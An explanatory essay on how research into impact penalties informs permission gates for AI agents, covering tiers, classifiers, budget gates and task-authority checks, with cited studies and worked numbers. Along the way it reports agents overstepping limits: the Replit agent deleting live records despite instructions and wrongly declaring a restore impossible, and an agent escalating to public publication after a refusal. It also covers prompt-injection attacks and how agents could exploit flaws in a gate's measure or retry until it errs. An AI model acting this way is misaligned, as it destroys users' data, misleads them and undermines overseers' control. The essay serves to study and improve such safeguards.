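# What research on impact penalties teaches about permission gates for AI agents

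## Impact penalties and impact gates

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions and observing what each one changes. Much of the vocabulary for agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as the position of every object in a room or the contents of every row in a database. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next. A *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to states or actions, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns the largest total. Many of today's agents run on large language models and act through *tool calls*. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database command and the table it applies to, and ordinary software carries it out.

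Agents often change things that their task does not require them to change. Designers can limit these side effects according to their size in two ways. An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward in proportion to the size of its effects, so the agent learns to prefer ways of doing its job that have smaller effects. An impact gate sits outside the agent and does not change its reward. It estimates the effects of each action the agent proposes, then allows the action, refuses it, downgrades it to a less committing action, or escalates it to a person.

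Alignment researchers have worked on impact penalties since about 2016 and have recorded in some detail how they go wrong, whereas impact gates have become common in commercial agents only recently. Both depend on a judgement of how large an effect is, so a flaw in that judgement may well carry over from penalties to gates. It is less clear whether the flaw would cause the gate to make wrong decisions, give the agent an incentive to behave badly, do both, or do neither.

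### The impact penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general formula that covers most of the penalties in the literature:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

The agent's reward in state sₜ is the designer's specified reward, R_spec, minus a penalty. The formula compares the actual state with a *baseline* bₜ, for instance the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference as a single number. Turner and Multicore note in *Impact Regularization* that research has concentrated on two such measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, which register changes in what the agent could still reach or achieve. The *scale* λ sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

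The standard illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which put the idea on the research agenda. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the direct path. If the robot is rewarded only for delivering the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the box earns a reward of 10, going round the vase reduces the reward by 1 because it takes longer, the moved box counts as a deviation of 4, and a broken vase adds 5. If the penalty is λ times the deviation, the direct route is worth 10 − 9λ and the detour 9 − 4λ. The robot still breaks the vase when λ is below 0.2 and goes round it when λ is between 0.2 and 2.25. Above 2.25 even the detour has a negative value, so the robot does best by standing still.

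A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues argued that it may not be feasible to list every such disruption beforehand. They therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, an idea that has reappeared in permission gates. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the environment may already reflect what people want. They also hoped that a penalty learned on one task would carry over to the next, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

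Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered a larger danger, a very powerful AI with a simple goal. Such an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet. Their AI maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R is the penalty, and μ weights the penalty, as λ does. They put an upper bound on u but not on R, so that no amount of success can outweigh unlimited disruption. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To keep that world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas interrupts it.

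One measure of impact that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed was the AI's expected effect on millions or billions of unrelated quantities, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They reasoned that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. With this measure, designers would not have to write down everything people value. Their work consisted of definitions and arguments, without experiments, and they listed several unsolved problems themselves.

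According to *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel's (2023) review of the field, any judgement of impact needs a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI makes the prediction and calculates its own penalty, whereas a gate moves that calculation outside the agent.

### The impact gate

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for permission gates, describes the usual setting. A user asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales and email the report to the leadership team. The agent calls a database tool to fetch the figures and an email tool to send the report, each time with credentials derived from the user's. The gate intercepts every call before it runs. Errico's version can allow the call, deny it, modify it, defer it until the situation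 is clearer, or require stronger authorisation. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, most production systems now let a person approve, reject or redirect what an agent proposes at some point.

An agent's confidence in an action is a poor guide to the harm the action could do, so a gate that stops actions only because the agent seems unsure can check the wrong ones. A search and an irreversible money transfer may each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but only the search is easy to repeat. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of 20-step tasks. When the gate concentrated its checks on the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of the tasks included at least one seriously harmful failure. The figure was 7.02% for a gate that also weighed consequence and reversibility, with the same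 range of checks and the same amount of computing. These results depend on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so they rank the rules but do not predict harm in a real deployment.

Designers have found three ways of building the estimate into a gate. The simplest is to sort effects beforehand into tiers. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university lecture slides with examples from autumn 2026, uses five:

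| Tier | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | read code, inspect logs | automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local reversible | edit a private copy of the code, run tests | automatic, with a record of changes and a clean-up |
| Shared reversible | draft a change for colleagues to review | notify someone |
| External consequential | send an email, publish a grade, deploy software | a person approves the exact action |
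| Irreversible or destructive | delete data, replace a master key | two people approve, or an emergency override |

The effect of an action decides its tier, however easy the action is to carry out. The slides open with an accident that shows why. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform, working for the software-business community SaaStr, ran one short command and erased live records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. Its instructions had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Those instructions were only words that the model could ignore, and a single set of credentials opened both the development database and the live one. (A restore later worked, although the agent had declared it impossible.)

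Tiers require someone to classify actions in advance. A coding agent can run almost any command, so developers have turned to a second model, called a classifier, that judges each action as it comes. Anthropic's Claude Code is the best-documented case. In its auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, the user's own rules apply first. Reading files and editing inside the project folder then mostly pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks actions such as production deployments and migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. The agent receives the reason for a block and may try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

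The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real-world impact rather than by the wording of the command. For example, if the agent writes commands into a file and then runs the file, the classifier judges the commands inside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The sample of 52 is small, but the actions came from actual work, so they are more informative than synthetic tests.

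OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. If the reviewer refuses, OpenAI has the main agent find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. In both products, the decision depends on what the user wanted as well as the size of the effect, so neither is a pure impact gate.

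The remaining form is a budget, which adds up impact over many actions. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses methods from insurance to do this. Its gate prices each action relative to a fixed safe default, a less committing action that can replace it. If the price fits within the remaining budget, the gate executes the original action. Otherwise, the safe default runs or a person decides. For example, the safe default for DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a database table, is to log a proposal to delete it. It is uncertain whether a budget helps. When Zhang and colleagues added one to their simulated gate, the share of tasks with serious harm rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computation. Once the budget was full, the gate used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

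The people who build gates mostly worry about more ordinary failures than Armstrong and Levinstein did. Anthropic tunes its classifier to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, such as an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. These failures are close to the accidents that concerned Amodei and colleagues, and this focus affects how much of the earlier research on penalties applies to gates. Some penalties fail because the agent has an incentive to exploit them. Others fail because they compare the world with the wrong baseline, which would mislead a gate even if the agent meant well.

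### Why lists of permissions fall short

Software has long controlled access with lists, such as which programs may read a folder or which users may run a command. An agent with an open-ended task brings back the problem of the many vases, because a list names commands and one command can have any number of effects. Permission to run programs in the language Python, for example, is permission to do whatever a Python program can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking them. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one. Auto mode suspends such rules, but Anthropic concedes in its engineering account that any list of them "will inevitably be incomplete".

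Asking the user about everything else does not close the gap, because users approve 97% of the prompts they see. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine prompts, and 13.6% stopped it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but the difference is still very large.

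Errico points out that an action's danger can depend on context, which a more detailed list of actions would not capture. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but it may be exactly what the user meant by "clean up my test data". An agent may also have permission to read customer data and permission to send email, but doing one after the other can leak the data. Lists are still useful for extreme cases. Errico keeps a class of actions that the gate forbids in any context, and Claude Code enforces the user's deny rules in every mode.

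### Moving a customer database

Suppose a company's agent has to move 40,000 customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records, pauses the nightly billing job, switches the website to the new database, resumes billing and deletes the old table. Staff keep editing customer records throughout. If someone corrects an address after the copy and before the switch, the correction exists only in the old table until the agent copies it to the new database.

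With an impact penalty, the agent would earn reward for a website that runs on the new database and lose some for any other difference from the baseline. A gate handles the same task as a series of tool calls. Under the five tiers, counting the old records is observation, and copying them into a database that nobody uses yet is a shared but reversible change. The switch is a deployment, which needs a person's exact approval, and the deletion needs two people. Pausing the billing job is harder to classify because it can be undone with one line, but customers receive no bills if the job is still off that night.

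Claude Code's classifier blocks production migrations by default, and a user's approval in conversation normally covers only the action it names, so permission to switch the website would not extend to deleting the old table. Chen's gate would allow the copying without counting it against the budget, whether it involved 40 records or 40,000, because copying only adds rows. It would allow the deletion only if that fit within the budget. Otherwise, the old table would stay, and the log would record that the agent had proposed deleting it.

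## Telling the task's own effects from side effects

Some tasks consist of making a large change. Retiring a database, for example, would count as a large effect on any sensible measure of impact, so a safeguard based on the size of effects has to allow some large ones and stop others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with two examples. In one, a vase stands on an agent's shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would do something irreversible by default, but the designer wants the first to walk round the vase and the second to break the eggs.

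### How an impact penalty separates the vase from the eggs

An agent with an impact penalty can get both cases right without a list of intended effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 5, and that the scale λ is 1:

| Option | Task reward | Deviation | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 5 | 5 |
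| Walk round the vase | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Break the eggs and make the omelette | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the eggs whole | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking through the vase and breaking the eggs have the same deviation and the same total. The agent treats them differently because its alternatives differ. It can avoid a penalty of 5 by going round the vase, which gives up only 1 unit of reward, but avoiding the same penalty by leaving the eggs whole would give up all 10. With these numbers, the agent goes round the vase and breaks the eggs for any λ between 0.2 and 2.

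However, the penalty only makes the agent avoid effects that it can avoid with little loss of reward, and does not detect what the designer intended. If the detour reduced the agent's reward by 6 units instead of 1, the agent would break the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues contrasted the penalty with a constraint, which no amount of reward can override. An agent required to keep its starting state reachable could never make the omelette, no matter how much the designer wanted one. A gate that refuses everything above a fixed limit is also a constraint, whatever incentives it gives the agent.

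### Why an impact number is not enough for a gate

The argument that such a gate cannot separate the vase from the eggs has four steps:

1. The gate receives one proposed action with an estimate of its impact, and allows the action if the estimate is within a limit.
2. A wanted action and an unwanted one can have the same impact, as the eggs and the vase do here.
3. A rule that depends only on the impact must treat them alike. A limit of 5 or more allows both, and a lower limit refuses both.
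4. The penalised agent told them apart by using the task reward and the value of its alternatives, and the gate has neither.

The gate needs both the task reward and the ability to compare alternatives. If it had the reward but judged each proposal alone, it would allow both actions, because each is worth 5 and that is better than doing nothing. Without the reward, a gate that compared alternatives would choose the one with the least impact, which means doing nothing instead of making the omelette.

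Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model this problem more generally in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their agent starts with only a guess about the true reward and learns the real one later. They prove that the value of its behaviour is the sum of the reward it can expect to collect before then and its ability to pursue a range of possible goals afterwards. A gate that measures lost options estimates something like the second part but not the first, and the expected reward is the only reason to accept a loss of options.

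If the gate refuses both actions and lets the agent look for another way, as Claude Code does after a block, the agent can propose a detour around the vase. But an omelette can't be made without breaking eggs, so that agent has to give up or find a person who knows that breaking them is part of the job.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides evidence on the second step of the argument, which is partly empirical. The study gave 201 office tasks to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each task, its designers specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Most of them came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything. On clear requests, 4.1% of the successful runs had side effects.

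Many of these side effects were no larger than the task itself. For example, one user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two messages with that subject. Forwarding the wrong one has about the same measurable impact as forwarding the right one. Another user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, which is arguably a smaller action than sending the reply.

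### Deleting the old table

The last step of the customer-database move raises the same problem. Suppose one company asks the agent to move its records and delete the old table, because its privacy policy forbids a second copy. Another asks only for the move and plans to keep the old table as a backup for a month. The command to delete the table would be identical in both cases, though only the first company asked for the deletion.

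A penalised agent would act differently in the two companies only if the designer had written the difference into the reward. If the first company's agent were rewarded for a working website but not for removing the old copy, it too would leave the table in place.

Chen's gate calculates the charge for a proposed action from the action itself, the state of the database, the history so far and the terms of the contract, but not from the user's request. In Chen's tests, the gate charged about 6,400 units for deleting a table. With a budget of 500, it would refuse the deletion for both companies, which protects the second company's backup but leaves the first company's job unfinished. With a budget of 6,500, it would allow both deletions, and the second company would lose its backup. Other gates that compare a number with a limit have the same problem. One version of Zhang and colleagues' simulated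 gate lets an action run directly only if its estimated harm is below a threshold. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes charging irreversible effects to a shared account and refusing any that would overdraw it.

A gate that has no information about the task can still be useful when the unwanted actions are mostly the large ones. Chen simulated a refund desk and counted losses from both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. The average loss was $302 with no gate and $52 with a gate that had a budget of 400, which still let through 63% of the agent's actions, weighted by their type and size. With a budget of 1,000, the average loss was $302 again. The simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses, so it shows that size can be a good proxy for whether an action is unwanted, but not how often it is.

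### Harmful, harmless and beneficial effects

In the omelette example, the penalised agent succeeds where the gate fails, but Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which the penalty fails too. An AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to production. To protect the environment, the designer penalises the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some possible waste products are toxic and others, such as oxygen, are harmless.

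Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two reactions each yield 100 tonnes of product, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 50 tonnes of oxygen. If each tonne of product earns 1 unit of reward and each tonne released incurs a penalty of λ, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 2λ and the harmless one 100 − 50λ. The toxic reaction scores higher than the harmless one for every λ above zero. Once λ exceeds 50, the system does best by shutting the plant.

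A gate that limits the mass of waste does no better. A limit below 2 tonnes blocks both reactions, a limit of at least 2 but less than 50 tonnes allows only the toxic one, and a limit of 50 tonnes or more allows both. The penalty gives the system an incentive to seek out the toxic reaction, while the gate makes a wrong decision about whichever reaction the agent proposes.

Knowing the task would not help here, because an instruction to produce as much as possible doesn't specify which waste is dangerous. The measure has to reflect how bad each kind of waste is. Lindner and colleagues point out that attainable utility allows this in principle, since a designer can choose which goals to include when measuring what the agent could still achieve. But the designer then has to write down what matters in the environment, which is much of the work a general impact measure was supposed to save.

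Side effects can also be good. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while running the plant, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. They concede that very beneficial surprises may be unlikely, but smaller ones are easy to imagine at a permission gate. For example, an agent copying customer records might notice 300 malformed postcodes and propose correcting them. A gate that measures impact by counting overwritten rows would treat this correction the same as corrupting 300 good postcodes.

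Stopping a beneficial effect usually does less harm at a gate than under a penalty, because a gate can pass the proposal to a person, whereas a penalised agent may never mention the postcodes. The company may also have good reasons to refuse, for instance if another system relies on the old format.

### Checking effects against the task

A gate can compare each effect with the task instead of judging it by size, as Qin, Zhuang and colleagues did in *AIRGuard* (2026). Under their rule, an action with outside effects may run only if the user's task and the governing policy justify both its target and its expected effect. Anything the agent reads while working can inform its reasoning but cannot give it permission. They designed the rule mainly against attackers who plant instructions in web pages, documents or software packages.

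AIRGuard first translates each tool call into a standard form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the document or other source that prompted it. It then looks for a matching grant of authority, which states who gave it, to which agent, for which targets and actions, and for how long. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, taking into account the task, the agent's earlier actions and how far it can trust the source and the target. It then chooses one of seven decisions: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine or block. The risk estimate can make the decision stricter, but it cannot authorise an action that the task and policy do not cover.

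This rule can tell the two companies apart because the first company's request covers deleting the old table and the second company's does not. Likewise, a request for an omelette covers breaking the eggs, but a request to cross the room does not cover breaking the vase. The gate needs neither a task reward nor a ranking of alternatives, because the request identifies the change.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard with four language models on two sets of tasks. On DTAP-150, which covers work such as finance, law and coding, AIRGuard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 7–27%, depending on the model, to 1–6%. On AgentTrap, which plants attacks in add-on skills and helper files, it cut the share from 13–64% to 3–10%. Putting the policy only in the agent's prompt achieved much less. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the prompt reduced the share from 22% to 17%, while the full gate reduced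 it to 4%.

The results for ordinary tasks bear more directly on the omelette problem, because they show how often the gate interferes with legitimate work. On DTAP-150, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell substantially, by 11 to 18 percentage points, to between 72% and 78%. With two rival defences, they completed only 42% to 60%. On AgentTrap the loss was at most 4 points. The gate also failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous in some AgentTrap attacks, which explains 11 of the 17 that still succeeded against the two GPT models.

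AIRGuard needs a statement of what each task may change, and most users do not write one. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive it from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. The resulting contract lists the effects the agent may cause, the steps it must complete, the details it may fill in later and how to verify the result. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a report to the project owner, the contract leaves the owner's address blank and specifies where the agent may look it up. A planted instruction cannot add a second recipient. None of 1,349 test attacks succeeded, and agents under attack still completed 77% of the tasks on one benchmark and 83% on the other.

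Impact measures were meant to make such statements unnecessary. Amodei and colleagues turned to them because nobody could list in advance everything an agent must not break. A list of what one task may change is much shorter and therefore more practical, but it can still have gaps. For example, a request to move a database may not mention pausing the billing job, so the gate has to infer whether the task includes it. And if two messages match "Alice's Q3 Plan email", the request does not identify the right one.

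### Asking a person which changes are acceptable

The agent can ask the user about effects the request doesn't cover. Zhang, Durfee and Singh described an early version of this idea in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). They represented the world as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows it may change some features and must not change others. It treats changes to the rest as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

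In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and two of them also require moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot first identifies the unknown features that could matter, which are those its best plan would change under some combination of answers. This rules out a third box and another door, because no best plan would touch them.

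The robot may then ask one question about at most k features. Let u(q, c) be the value of its best safe plan after it asks about the features in q, when c is the set of features that the user would really let it change. The maximum regret of a question is the most that the robot could lose by not asking a different one:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. In 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the researchers' algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when many features mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, extends the approach to agents that start with no safe plan. Such an agent asks about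 side effects until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask about as few as possible.

Choosing questions this way could reduce the number of prompts that users of coding agents approve almost automatically. Before moving the database, an agent could ask once whether it may pause billing and delete the old table. But the method requires a complete model of what every action does and a predefined list of features. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure of impact so that designers would not have to define disruptions through such a list. A gate that receives one action at a time would also need the agent's plan to determine which questions matter.

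Lindner and colleagues suggest that when the impact measure is high, the agent should ask the designer for feedback instead of being penalized. That would work for the omelette, since a person can immediately confirm that the eggs are meant to break. At the chemical plant, a threshold of 10 tonnes would prompt a question about the oxygen but not about the toxic waste.

A person's answer can also be wrong about the facts. In one of Chen's experiments, agents had to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 6,500, two of the three models deleted it in all five of their runs. A gate that checked the action against the request would probably have allowed the deletion too, because retiring the table was the task. Similarly, a manager who approves deleting the old customer table may not know that it holds the only copy of an address that someone corrected during the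 move. Comparing the two tables would reveal the missing correction. It is therefore still necessary to measure what a deletion would destroy, even when someone has approved it.

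## Whether an outside gate gives the agent an incentive to work around it

An agent with an impact penalty gains whenever its measured impact falls, even if the world is no better off, and this causes several of the known failures of penalties. A gate doesn't change the agent's reward. The argument is that the agent therefore gains nothing from a low measurement and has no reason to exploit a flaw in it. The flaw would still cause mistakes, but only when the agent happened to propose an action that the gate misjudged.

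This argument separates two kinds of failure. A *wrong decision* occurs when the gate allows an action it should have refused, or refuses one it should have allowed. An *incentive* exists when a flaw makes some unwanted behaviour more rewarding, so that the agent comes to choose it. Suppose a gate counts deleted rows but not rows overwritten with blanks. If one proposal in a hundred happens to blank out rows, the gate wrongly allows that one. An agent with an incentive to keep the count low would blank out rows whenever it had to remove any.

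Whether a gate gives an agent an incentive to work around it depends on the agent. The agent may plan without considering the gate, read refusals and replan, or have learned its behaviour with the gate in place.

### A hard limit puts a price on impact

A limit can change what an agent chooses without changing its reward. Write R(π) for the reward the agent expects from a plan π, D(π) for the plan's measured impact and B for the gate's limit. An agent that plans with the limit in mind has to solve this problem:

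maximise R(π) subject to D(π) ≤ B

The condition on the right is a constraint. The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the quantity being maximised, with a weight λ called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

R(π) − λ · (D(π) − B)

Since B is fixed, the ranking of plans depends only on R(π) − λ · D(π), which has the same form as an impact penalty. The designer chooses λ for a penalty, but under a limit the problem determines λ as the rate at which the agent's best reward would rise if the limit were looser.

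Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan with measured impact d yields a reward of 12d − d². Without a limit, the agent chooses an impact of 6 and earns 36. With a limit of 4, it chooses 4 and earns 32. At that point, reward rises at a rate of 4 per extra unit of impact, so λ is 4. An agent with no limit but a penalty of 4 per unit would maximise 8d − d² and would also choose an impact of 4.

The agent at the limit can gain from any flaw in the measure. If it can hide one unit of impact from the measure, it can raise its real impact to 5 and earn 35 instead of 32. It would gain the same amount by actually avoiding one unit of impact elsewhere. If the limit were 6 or more, λ would be zero and the agent would gain nothing from either. A limit therefore gives the agent a reason to lower its measured impact only when the limit constrains it, whereas a penalty applies to every unit of impact.

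The match between limit and penalty is exact in smooth problems like this one. When an agent has only a few indivisible options, there may be no λ that reproduces its choice under the limit. The two also differ when rewards become very large. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studied this in a small simulated world where a neural network can bring water to people who ask for it or earn reward from its own task. A learned measure scores how acceptable each action is for the people affected. A veto then restricts the network to actions that score at least one half, or to the highest-scoring actions if none do.

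Balogh proves that the veto keeps the network's choice within the permitted set no matter how large the network's own reward grows. A fixed penalty achieves this only if that reward has an upper bound and the penalty is large enough. For example, a penalty of 10 fails once the harmful option earns 11 more than the harmless one. But Balogh assumes that the veto stays in place and has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep it. Even if a gate sets a hard limit on what an agent can do through it, the agent may still gain from the gate's absence.

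### An agent that takes no account of the gate

The argument for gates is strongest when the agent does not react to them. Chen created this situation to compare budgets. Three language models each worked through four database scenarios 30 times with no gate. Chen then replayed the 360 recorded sequences of proposals through the gate with different budgets. The recorded proposals could not change in response to a refusal, so any difference in the results came from the gate's rules.

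In a replay, a flawed measure can only make the gate decide wrongly. If the gate assigns too low a penalty to pausing the billing job, it will allow some pauses it should have stopped, but the agent will not try to pause the job more often as a result. Testers can then use a sample of ordinary proposals to estimate the harm.

These estimates apply to a working agent only if it is equally indifferent to refusals. That indifference also makes the agent less useful, because it cannot look for another way to do the task when the gate wrongly refuses an action. Commercial gates therefore tell the agent about refusals.

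### An agent that reads refusals and replans

A language model reads a refusal before choosing its next action, so it can react without further training. A model that has learned to finish tasks will often look for another route. That route may be safer than the refused one, or the gate may merely rate it as safer.

Claude Code relies on this reaction. Anthropic sends each refusal back with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith, look for a safer path and not work around the block. The agent then usually has to retry only once after a mistaken refusal. Refusals are fairly common. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one, according to Anthropic.

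Anthropic also describes three incidents among its own staff in which the gate stopped a harmful action and the agent then found a safer path or asked the user. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to finish the job by proposing to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which would have had a much larger effect. A refusal by a gate is an obstacle like the failed upload, so the gate has to check the agent's next proposal as carefully as the one it refused.

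Replanning also gives an imperfect gate more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic's classifier has a miss rate of 17% on real work. If an agent made three attempts at the same harmful result, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that flags a danger once will probably flag it again. But an agent that keeps trying until something passes will tend to find the gate's errors, even if it doesn't intend to. This is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that the agent is stopped after three refusals in a row.

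Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what agents do when they are refused permission. They gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks, first with full access to the computer and then under restrictions typical of a large company. The strictest setting limited network access to an approved list, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. These restrictions were fixed rather than based on estimates of impact, and the agents encountered them only as ordinary error messages.

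The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that the researchers could show were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks. The median cost of a run had roughly tripled, and 97% of the increase came from building alternatives, such as compiling a set of tools from source code when the usual download was unavailable.

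Such alternatives were legitimate. The operating system enforced the restrictions, and the 82 tasks could be completed without breaking them. The remaining seven tasks required something the policy prohibited, and 67.8% of runs on them included at least one blocked action, compared with 14.4% on tasks where the standard solution still worked. As expected, agents run into more refusals when there is no permitted route, but continued effort is also least useful on those tasks.

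The wording of a refusal may affect what the agent tries next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around language models, says that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends naming the person or rule that refused the action and stating that the action did not run. The guide does not settle whether models try a refused action again in another form, and it says that clear wording can discourage this but not prevent it.

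### How Chen's budget gate works

Chen's gate makes it possible to count what agents propose after a refusal. Its cycle has three stages:

1. **Quote.** The gate translates the model's proposal into a standard form, checks it against the current state of the database, looks up the safe default and estimates a charge. Nothing outside the gate changes, and the budget stays the same.
2. **Bind.** If the charge fits within the remaining budget, the gate sets that amount aside and issues a signed token for the action. Otherwise it uses the safe default or asks a person. Two agents that share a budget cannot both spend the same part of it.
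3. **Commit.** The software that carries out actions accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the relevant data still match the quote. If the data have changed, the gate has to issue a new quote or use the safe default.

The model never holds the database password, so it can propose an action but cannot run one itself. This does not protect against stolen credentials or a compromised execution program, which Chen leaves to other defences.

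The charge compares two possible futures. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines it as follows:

c(a) = max[0, ρ(Lₐ) − ρ(L₀)]

Lₐ is the total loss by the end of the task if action a runs, and L₀ is the total loss if the safe default runs instead. Both assume the same behaviour afterwards. The rule ρ turns an uncertain loss into one number. Chen fixes the safe default in advance so that the operator cannot choose a convenient comparison after seeing the charge. An action that reduces risk uses none of the budget, but it does not restore any that was already used.

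For ρ, Chen mainly uses a formula that gives extra weight to severe losses:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)]

E is the average over possible outcomes, and a larger γ makes the result more cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the old customer table has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise causes none, while recording a proposal to delete it causes no loss. The average loss from deletion is 100, but with γ set to 0.005 the charge is about 551.

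Because the estimate may be too low, the gate adds a safety margin. When an action runs, the gate deducts the resulting charge, written c̄, from the budget:

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − c̄ₜ

With a margin of 49, the gate would deduct 600 for the deletion, even if the table turns out to be worthless. A budget of 1,000 would allow the deletion and leave 400, which is too little for a second deduction of 600.

### What the models proposed after a refusal

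Chen tested the gate with three models working live on a real database: gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. One task was to retire the table that only looked unused, and the other was to clear out rows marked as old. Each model attempted each task five times, each with a different random seed, under several gate settings.

Without a gate, the simulated loss was 1,350 for the table and 700 for the rows. With a budget of 500, there was no loss in any of the 30 runs. This is encouraging but not a hard test of the gate, because the harmful actions would have required roughly 6,400 and 5,750 units. To get past the gate, the models would have needed to find a form of the action that it counted at less than a tenth of the usual amount.

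After a first refusal, the models went on to make between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals on average. Chen counted only proposals that carry a charge, so reading data did not count:

| Model | Retiring the table | Clearing old rows |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The order of the models reversed between the tasks, so the trial does not show which models are more persistent in general. Each figure comes from five runs, so some of the differences could also be due to chance. One of the runs for the lowest figure, 1.0, included a failed call to the model.

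A further proposal after a refusal does not prove that the agent is evading the gate. Chen's count includes every charged action after the first refusal, including those unrelated to the refused one. A task that needs three changes to a database will produce more proposals even if the agent accepts the first refusal. An agent may also respond as the gate's designers want, for example by renaming the old customer table instead of deleting it. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, treats refusals as part of normal operation, because the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. Its settings let a developer tell the agent to ask for permission, suggest a way to avoid the resource, or retry until it has permission.

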